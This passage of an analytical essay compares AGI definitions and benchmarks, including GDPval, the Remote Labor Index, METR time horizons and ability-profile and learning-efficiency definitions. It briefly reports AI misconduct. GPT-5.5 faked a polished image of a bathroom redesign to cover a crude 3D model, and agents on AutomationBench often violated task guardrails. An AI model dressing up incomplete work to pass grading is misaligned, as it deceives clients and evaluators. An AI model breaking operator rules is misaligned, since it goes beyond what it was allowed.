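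The rise from 2.5% to 21% can't be attributed entirely to better models, because the test setup changed too. Brand and Burnham had worried that the first tests understated what the models could do, because each agent had only an hour per project and a computer without much of the relevant software. The index's designers told them that they had already upgraded the setup, and that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% with it. By July, after further upgrades, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. These changes seem sensible if the aim is to find out what AI can do.

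Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time at launch, compared with 71% for GDPval, but when nearly all the work is bad, evaluators can agree by rejecting nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved. Their evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison. That was enough to notice that a video lasted eight seconds when the client had ordered eight minutes, but it may not be enough to find a subtle error in an architectural plan.

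Replacing the human evaluators with software has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older AI models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people. In one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, while its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to discover this, and agents are still poor at operating such programs. The automated judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order.

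Despite its name, the Remote Labor Index is not a representative sample of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which must lower the score relative to the real market. They also left out tutoring, customer service and project management because these require talking to clients or working in a team, which may well raise the score. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and includes a lot of design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

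Because each project has a price, agents can also be scored by the value of the projects they complete, rather than the number. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it succeeded mostly at cheap ones.

Mazeika and colleagues believe that a very high score would be evidence of more general abilities. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could automate all current remote work "without overfitting", they argue, would probably have many of the general cognitive skills of humans and could learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the condition about overfitting, because a collection of narrow programs could score well on this test, as it could on Nilsson's employment test.

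### Why the two tests disagreed

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at "medium". The different settings can hardly explain a gap of that size.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A specified deliverable | A whole freelance project |
| Source | Experts wrote it for the test | Mostly past work for clients |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
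| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Success | Graders prefer the output or call a tie | As good as the professional's, and a client would accept it |

One explanation is that a whole project has more parts that can go wrong. If a project has ten components and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently, it will get all ten right only 11% of the time. The agent will seem quite good to someone who grades the components separately, but the client will usually be unhappy with the project. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators found missing components, truncated videos or other signs of incomplete work in 36% of the deliverables they analysed.

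The grading rules also matter, though perhaps less than they first appear to. Poor work can win a comparison, since a grader who sees two poor quotes must still choose one or call a tie, while a client could reject both. But clients often accept work that is worse than an expert's. If the ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables are typical, around 80% of its output on GDPval was at least acceptable. On the Remote Labor Index, where work had to be acceptable and also match the professional's, GPT-5 succeeded 1.7% of the time. The requirement to match the professional is unlikely to explain most of this difference.

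The type of work is probably the biggest reason the two tests' results differ. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and language models are much better with text than with images, video or 3D shapes. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed because they could not check their own work in fields such as architecture and game development. The agents' few successes included report writing, logos, sound effects and code for interactive charts. If the index had included all the writing jobs on Upwork, the two tests would have looked less contradictory.

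On GDPval, models do best on tasks that take people under two hours and get steadily worse as tasks get longer. Length seems to matter less on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found no such decline. If anything, success rose slightly with the hours a professional had needed. Models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

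### METR's time horizon

METR's measure depends on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, which does not hold on the Remote Labor Index. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted to express a model's ability in units that people understand, so they timed people with relevant expertise on a large collection of tasks and measured how a model's success rate fell as the human time increased. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

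According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the original 170 tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and METR meant them to represent work that could help with AI research. They were not a cross-section of paid work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) counts 228 tasks in a later version of the set.

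One of METR's tasks is to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from examples. It takes a skilled person nearly an hour. The model tries the task several times, and software scores each attempt automatically. If it succeeds in six attempts out of ten, METR has a success rate of 60% for a task of about an hour. It collects such results for tasks of every length and fits an S-shaped curve through them. In its simplest form, the curve for a task of length *t* is:

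probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The time horizon is *h*, because the probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The other number, *b*, determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes; GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

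The warning is there because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the point where it fails half the time, and a very capable model fails few of them. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it discarded some of the results, which left it without data for several long tasks. Its estimate was then 71 hours, according to R&D World, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or about a day and a half to nearly six years of working time. METR said that it did not consider any of its figures for the model robust. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward, follows METR's rule and omits models above 16 hours.

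The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human. People often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended, but a model with a 16-hour horizon might spend twenty minutes or two days on a task that takes a human 16 hours.

The 50% threshold is also much lower than most employers would want. METR publishes an 80% horizon too, and it is a lot shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the original figures were about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a factor of four. That is what the formula gives when *b* is 1. If the same curve applied to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the reliable range would shrink quickly:

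| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, and the real curve may have a different slope. How much the lower rows matter depends on the job. A programmer who can test the code immediately may be happy with an agent that fails half the time, but someone who prepares tax returns probably wouldn't be.

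Some doubts concern the human times themselves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but that the relationship has a noticeable kink for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* describes METR's trend as impressively clear, which suggests that it measures something real, but also notes that some tasks are quick for people and hard for AI, such as simple spatial reasoning, and that software could score all of METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks, so progress on them may well be faster than on work that only a person can judge.

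Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to predict that, if their results generalise to real software work, AI could within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. The Center for AI Safety decided against using time horizons for the Remote Labor Index because the curve fits the data poorly. A 16-hour time horizon on tasks like METR's is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can do two days' work for an architect.

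### Other tests of office work

APEX-Agents, from Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor clutters the agent's computer with duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects so that the agent has to find what is relevant. An AI grader checks the answer against a list of facts. Brand and Burnham reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%. They thought the models might have scored higher with a simpler harness, since this one made them manage 79 separate tools.

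AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, is another test of agents. OpenAI reports scores of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version, also counts how often agents violate the guardrails in a task. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.55 violations per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.66, and an employer would probably not keep an assistant who broke rules that often, even if the work was good.

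Agents' Last Exam tests long professional workflows from dozens of industries, and published scores for the same model vary widely. OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists the same model with a pass rate of 42.6%, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4%. It also gives Astra a "score" of 73.1%, which presumably includes partial credit. The test version, harness and scoring rule could all contribute to these differences.

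### What the tests leave out

Most jobs require workers to figure out what needs doing, but GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's tasks all supply a definite assignment. Many of the agents on the Remote Labor Index were told "Do not ask any questions", whereas a good freelancer would ask about an unclear brief. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less guidance by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The researchers list the lack of interaction among GDPval's limitations and say they are working on more interactive versions.

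Other tests have started to address this. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench checks whether agents notice that information is missing and ask useful questions about it. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with about 80%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%.

The tests also leave out work with colleagues and the context an employee builds up over months of it. Brand and Burnham note that tasks on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents are all isolated from a company's wider policies and strategy. They therefore expect AI that scores highly to change office jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time on execution and more on delegating and checking. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score on their Remote Labor Index might still be worse than humans at the kinds of work they excluded, including work in teams.

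In these tests, no one is responsible for errors in the work. A structural engineer who signs off a drawing may have to answer for it years later, and clients pay partly for that accountability. GDPval graders only decide which of two files is better, and Remote Labor Index evaluators only imagine being the client. Even if a model won every comparison, it would still be unclear who is liable for mistakes the graders missed.

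The tests in this section also leave out physical work. A system could score 100% on all of them without being able to do the work of the dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides on Nilsson's list.

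## Definitions based on a profile of human mental abilities

An ability-profile definition needs a list of mental abilities, instead of jobs, and a way to compare a machine with people on each one. Google DeepMind researchers worked on the comparison first, in their 2023 framework "Levels of AGI", but did not specify a set of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a full list of abilities in 2025, and Google DeepMind proposed a different one in 2026.

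### Levels of AGI

In their 2023 framework, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues grade a system on its performance and generality. According to the definitions quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), performance is how the system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance.

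*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the six levels of the performance scale. Level 0 is no AI, and level 1 is "Emerging". A "Competent" system, at level 2, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. At level 5, "Superhuman", a system outperforms everybody. The word "skilled" matters because most adults cannot play the board game go, for example, so even a weak go program would beat them. Each level has a narrow and a general version. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays go, was a virtuoso narrow system, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a superhuman narrow one.

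*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) identifies competent AGI as the level closest to what most people mean by AGI. A system at this level matches the median skilled adult on "most cognitive tasks", where "most" is as hard to define precisely as it is in OpenAI's charter.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. They want the tasks to have real-world value, whether economic, social or artistic, and they regard physical abilities as a bonus, not a requirement. They also judge capability rather than deployment, so a system that can do the tasks qualifies even if nobody has released it. Nilsson came to the same view about his employment test.

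Two papers report where earlier AI systems fell in the framework, but these ratings don't apply to models released since. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that systems from around 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Morris and colleagues regarded the systems of their time as "Competent" narrow AI. Both descriptions could be right, since a model can match skilled adults on a few tasks and fall short on most others.

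Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework has only two values for generality, narrow and general. They propose five, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. A finer scale would help describe a system that can do half of all cognitive tasks, but someone would still have to define those tasks.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities developed by psychologists who study intelligence tests. The theory is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop it, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

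The evidence for the theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding abilities that nobody can observe directly. A researcher gives many different tests to a large group of people and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose a vocabulary test and a reading test have a correlation of 0.6, as do two tests of mentally rotating shapes, but each language test has a correlation of only 0.3 with each shape test. The obvious explanation is that one ability helps with both language tests and another helps with both shape tests.

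Factor analysis turns this guess into numbers called loadings, which measure how closely each test follows the hidden ability. If a single ability accounts for everything two tests have in common, then:

correlation between the tests = loading of the first test × loading of the second test

Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.75 for reading would produce the correlation of 0.6. Many other pairs of loadings would too, so researchers need a large battery of tests to settle on one set.

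The hidden abilities also correlate with one another, as the 0.3 in the example suggests, so researchers can repeat the analysis on the abilities themselves. CHC theory therefore has three layers, as *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as inductive reasoning. The middle layer contains about 16 broad abilities, such as working memory. At the top is the g factor, which is more closely related to some broad abilities than to others. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals were based on CHC theory, openly or not, by the 2000s.

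All of this evidence concerns differences between people. If everybody in the sample gets full marks on a test, the test correlates with nothing, and factor analysis cannot detect the ability behind it. For example, nearly every healthy adult can say what they talked about yesterday. A psychologist ranking job applicants would learn very little by asking them to do this, but the question is very useful for testing a chatbot, which may lack the ability.

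### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the broad layer of CHC theory and made each worth ten points out of 100. They then scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
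| Mathematics | Work out the chance that one of several dice shows a six | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
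| Visual processing | Spot the flat shape that will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is divided into narrower ones, each worth its own number of points. On-the-spot reasoning has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people know), one for planning and one for adaptation. In one theory-of-mind question, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

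The example given for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which a person or machine sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape. The sorter learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and zero for adaptation. GPT-4 scored zero on all five.

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 19 came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. GPT-4 could not process sound. GPT-5 got all four points for recognising speech and two of the three for its own voice, but none for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm or judging music. On vision, it got about half the points for perceiving and generating images and none for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape.

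GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4 in three of the ten abilities. Both models got four of the six points for producing words and ideas quickly from memory, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as facts. One question that tests for hallucinations asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, though he never fought there. Both models also got no points for storing new long-term memories. In the speed tests, they earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic, but none for the other seven items, including reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

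These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for that year's leading models. In October 2025, they had thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues left specialised economic know-how out of the list because they wanted to define human-level AI, and no one person has the skills of a whole economy. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. They also argue that earning money is poor evidence of general intelligence, because the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. This is a good objection to the $100 billion profit threshold from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, but it has less force against OpenAI's charter, because the iPhone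 does not outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

### Turning ten scores into one

The 57% total is a simple sum, which makes GPT-5's inability to form new memories look like a fairly small problem. Perfect long-term storage, with nothing else changed, would raise the total only to 67%.

Other ways of combining the ten scores treat the missing ability very differently. A geometric mean multiplies the scores, each as a fraction of its maximum, and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A minimum uses only the lowest score.

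| Aggregation rule | GPT-5 as scored | With 1 of 10 points for storage | With all 10 points for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 57% | 58% | 67% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 61% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its overall power. If they are right, the minimum or the geometric mean of the component scores fits their idea better than the sum, because the sum can be high when nine components are good and one is broken.

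However, both stricter rules show progress poorly. GPT-4 has four zeros, so it would also score 0%, even though GPT-5 did better on seven of the ten abilities. The geometric mean is also too sensitive near zero, because GPT-5 would rise from 0% to 49% by gaining a single point for storage.

The three rules agree at 100%, because each requires full marks on everything. The choice of rule affects every lower score, including any claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. If the threshold were lowered to 90%, the choice would also affect which systems count as AGI, since a system with no long-term storage could pass under the sum but not under the other two rules.

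### Weights, and abilities that support each other

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, which leads to some odd results. For example, a system earns one point for planning, the same as for drawing a lot of circles with a mouse in 20 seconds.

Reynolds argues that equal weighting is not neutral, because it amounts to a strong claim that every ability matters equally. He would set the weights from two kinds of evidence, namely how closely each ability follows the g factor in people and how much the other abilities depend on it:

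weight = *λ* × (share of g-loadings) + (1 − *λ*) × (share of dependence)

He suggests a *λ* between 0.6 and 0.9, so that the human data count for more than his judgements about dependence. His illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 7% for long-term storage and 6% for speed. With the full set of weights, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 64%, and GPT-4's from 27% to about 30%.

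Reynolds argues that a system that cannot retain new information lacks something essential to general intelligence. Yet his weights make storage count for less than equal weights do, and perfect storage would add only seven points to GPT-5's score. He presents the weights as a starting point and hopes that experiments on AI systems will eventually improve them. Such an experiment might involve weakening one ability and measuring how much the others decline. But if storage is essential, a different rule for combining the scores would reflect that better than different weights.

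Reynolds's deeper objection is to treating intelligence as a checklist. He borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of science, where the standard example is a biological species. Members of a species share many features because of mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry, but an individual can lack some of those features and still belong. Reynolds thinks human intelligence is similar. When stress weakens somebody's working memory, for example, they may manage their attention more carefully or rely more on what they already know.

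On this account, general intelligence includes the mechanisms that keep abilities working under strain, which a single round of testing cannot detect. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems one day but only 30% on similar problems the next, a drop that testing only on the first day would miss.

He therefore proposes three extra measurements. One is whether things that a tester has taught the model survive into later sessions without outside help. Another is whether the model makes fewer mistakes when it gets several attempts and a chance to reflect. The remaining measurement concerns the whole profile. Testers repeat the ten tests under changed conditions, for instance after a delay, and calculate the average correlation *r* between the old scores and the new ones. Then:

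profile stability = (1 + *r*) / 2

This formula has a serious flaw, because a correlation depends on the shape of the profile and not on its overall level. If every score fell by half after a delay, *r* would still be 1 and the model would appear perfectly stable. Rank correlation and cosine similarity, the two alternatives Reynolds recommends, would also miss this decline. The formula would also give 0.5 to a new profile unrelated to the old one, which makes the model seem much more stable than it is. Testers would need to publish the scores alongside the stability figure.

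The checklist is also less static than Reynolds suggests. The storage tests of Hendrycks and colleagues already measure whether learning lasts, since they include questions about yesterday's conversation and last weekend's film. Reynolds' proposal adds most for the other nine abilities, where a system could get full marks in one session and never be retested.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

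In both of these proposals, a grader compares the machine with a description of what people can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing it with actual people. The team, all at Google DeepMind, included Morris and Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. The paper argues that earlier attempts to measure progress do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

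Eight of their ten faculties are basic building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as text, speech and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites because they require several of the basic faculties at once. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate category for social skills and spread them across other abilities. Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they include control of a body or a robot (under generation) and specialist knowledge of fields such as law, finance and medicine (under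 memory).

The evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

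The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. This is a lower standard than the 2023 framework's "skilled adults", at least for specialised tasks.

Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that beats the median person on all ten faculties, and say that it would probably do well in many real situations. This bar is higher than it looks, because very few people are above the median on all ten, and anyone who is must be much more well-rounded than the median person. If the faculties were independent, the share of people who met the bar would be one half multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in a thousand. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share must be larger, but it is still certain to be well below half.

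Burnell and colleagues do not add the ten percentages together or say which profile would amount to AGI. They say that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, which is close to judging a system by its lowest score. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten, they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample of people captures everything that humans can do.

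The paper has no results for real systems, because many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues say that good benchmarks exist for some areas, such as problem solving and world knowledge, but that there are large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Google DeepMind tried to fill these gaps, and one in executive functions, with a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced prizes worth $200,000 for new tests. The two best entries in each of the five categories would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each. Entrants could submit work from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

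One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE. *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, Eros Innovation, says that GAUGE measures how well a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when its confidence is low. The second measure matters because a model may say it is unsure of an answer and then give it anyway. The researchers tested eight models on questions from mathematics, logic and general knowledge.

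Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of Turn Bench's creators, describes a farming game in which the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes halfway through, so a good player may have to abandon the original plan. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but then wrote that it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

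Tests like these are useful, but most of the framework still has to be carried out. zxsimon's five human testers found a second set of games trivial. This shows that the games are easy for some people, but placing a model at the 40th or 60th percentile of adults requires the large, representative sample that Burnell and colleagues asked for.

### Human tests and machine minds

A more basic problem for both lists is that a test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. A person who can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head must have an excellent working memory, but a pocket calculator's ability to multiply them doesn't show that it has one.

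Psychologists trust their tests partly because decades of evidence link the scores to other things, including success at work. As zxsimon points out, very little evidence of this kind exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on practical tasks. They have good theoretical reasons to expect a connection, since a system that cannot plan should struggle with long projects, but this is still a prediction.

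Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities separately, so they rely less on the assumption that one skill predicts another. By testing this way, they found that a model with full marks in mathematics could not remember a conversation. Still, a grader who sees a model sort cards correctly has to assume that it could also adapt to new rules in an office or a kitchen.

They also cite studies finding that AI systems' capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train them. This suggests that models, like people, tend to be good at many things or at few. But it does not show that the ten abilities are the right way to divide machine cognition, because if extra training improved everything at once, the scores would rise together however cognition was divided.

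Another response is to judge a system by what it accomplishes and not how, as Burnell and colleagues do and Morris and colleagues did before them. On this view, it does not matter whether a machine "really" has metacognition, as long as it reliably stops when a task is beyond its abilities. zxsimon finds it strange to say that language models have cognitive abilities at all, but accepts that they behave in ways that people would attribute to such abilities in a human.

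This approach still needs behaviour that is stable enough to measure. A model's score depends on the wording of the prompt as well as the model's ability, so zxsimon would prefer to test each model with many different prompts and report the range of scores. Burnell and colleagues similarly argue that a test's format can raise or lower scores, in people as well as machines, for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

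A list of human abilities can also miss what machines do differently. Language models take in text directly, without seeing letters on a page, which no person can do. Burnell and colleagues decided that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a human who reads it. They expect future systems to have abilities outside their scheme, and they think some human abilities will probably prove irrelevant to machines. Irrelevant abilities are the bigger problem for a definition that requires every ability on the list, because a system could fail to qualify as AGI only because it lacks an ability it doesn't need.

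### When software supplies the missing ability

The two groups disagree most clearly about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds such as web search and very long inputs "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs require a lot of computation and are not enough for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that connecting a model to a search engine hides both its unreliable memory of what it learned in training and its lack of any memory of what has happened since.

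Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their products work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testing a bare model would also reveal little about the product that people use. They accept that counting the tools is strange, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also ruin a test. If a system looks up the answers to a history quiz online, the quiz measures its ability to search instead of its memory. They therefore suggest deciding whether to allow tools test by test, and at least giving the human participants the same tools. A system with web access would then have less of an advantage, because the people could look up the answers too.

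The disagreement could change a system's score by ten points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Suppose a company gives its assistant a notes file, and the assistant adds a summary at the end of every conversation and reads the file at the start of the next. It can now recall yesterday's shopping list, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as an example of a test of long-term storage. Burnell and colleagues would presumably credit it with memory, because the notes are part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably consider the file another contortion, because they want an integrated memory and suggest, as one possibility, a component that continually adjusts the model itself.

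However, a grader would have to know about the notes file to refuse the points, and that requirement is hard to reconcile with a definition that anyone is supposed to be able to apply by setting tasks. Reynolds would ask whether such an aid extends an ability the system has or substitutes for one it lacks. One way to find out is to remove the aid and test again, but an outsider testing a commercial product may not be able to do that.

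A harder test might show whether an assistant with a notes file has adequate memory, without examining its internal workings. A shopping list fits in a notes file, but much of what a new employee learns in three months does not, such as which clients exaggerate and when a colleague who says "fine" means the opposite. If the assistant could learn such things as well as a person does, it would be difficult to say what its memory lacked.

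## Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns

Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties includes learning. A learning-efficiency definition makes learning the main criterion, on the view that a system that picks up new skills quickly doesn't need to have many skills already. François Chollet proposed the best-known definition of this kind in 2019, partly in response to an earlier, more abstract definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

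### Universal intelligence

Legg developed the earlier definition with Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. They collected dozens of informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they expressed this definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a maze or a game of chess. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and then chooses an action. Its universal intelligence is:

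Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its score.
- *μ* is one environment.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment *μ*, between 0 and 1.
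- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 2 bits has a weight of 1/4, and one with a complexity of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32.

| | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the harder environment | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
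| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 |

Agent B collects more reward overall, but agent A is more intelligent by this measure because it does better in the simple environment. Legg and Hutter meant the weights as a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The weights also keep the score finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

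Nobody can compute the score exactly, partly because the sum is infinite but mainly because of *K*. To be sure of having found the shortest program for an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones. Researchers can only approximate the measure, for instance by testing agents on a random sample of short programs.

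The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can greatly affect an agent's score. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every computable agent gets nearly the highest possible score under some language.

The formula has no human reference point. It would score a person like any other agent, and probably not very well, since most of the environments would look to us like meaningless streams of symbols. The measure can rank two agents in principle, but it has no threshold at which an agent becomes an AGI.

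Learning affects the score because the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, and any time it spends finding out reduces its reward. But the formula gives the same credit to an agent that works out the rules of a game as to one whose designers built the rules in. Chollet objected to giving this kind of credit.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in 2019, had trained on the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. Its skill at *Dota 2* is weak evidence of how well it would play a different game.

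Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into new skill. For a single task and a single course of training, the core of his formula is a ratio:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

**Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that training does not reveal. It is 0 if the system can pass by reusing the best solution to its practice problems, and close to 1 if that solution is nearly useless for the real task.

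**Priors** are the part of the solution that evolution or a programmer built into the system before training began.

**Experience** is the relevant information the system received during training, added up over every step. Information counts only if the system did not already have it at that step. A lesson that a pupil absorbs the first time counts once, but one that the pupil keeps forgetting and has to hear a hundred times counts a hundred times.

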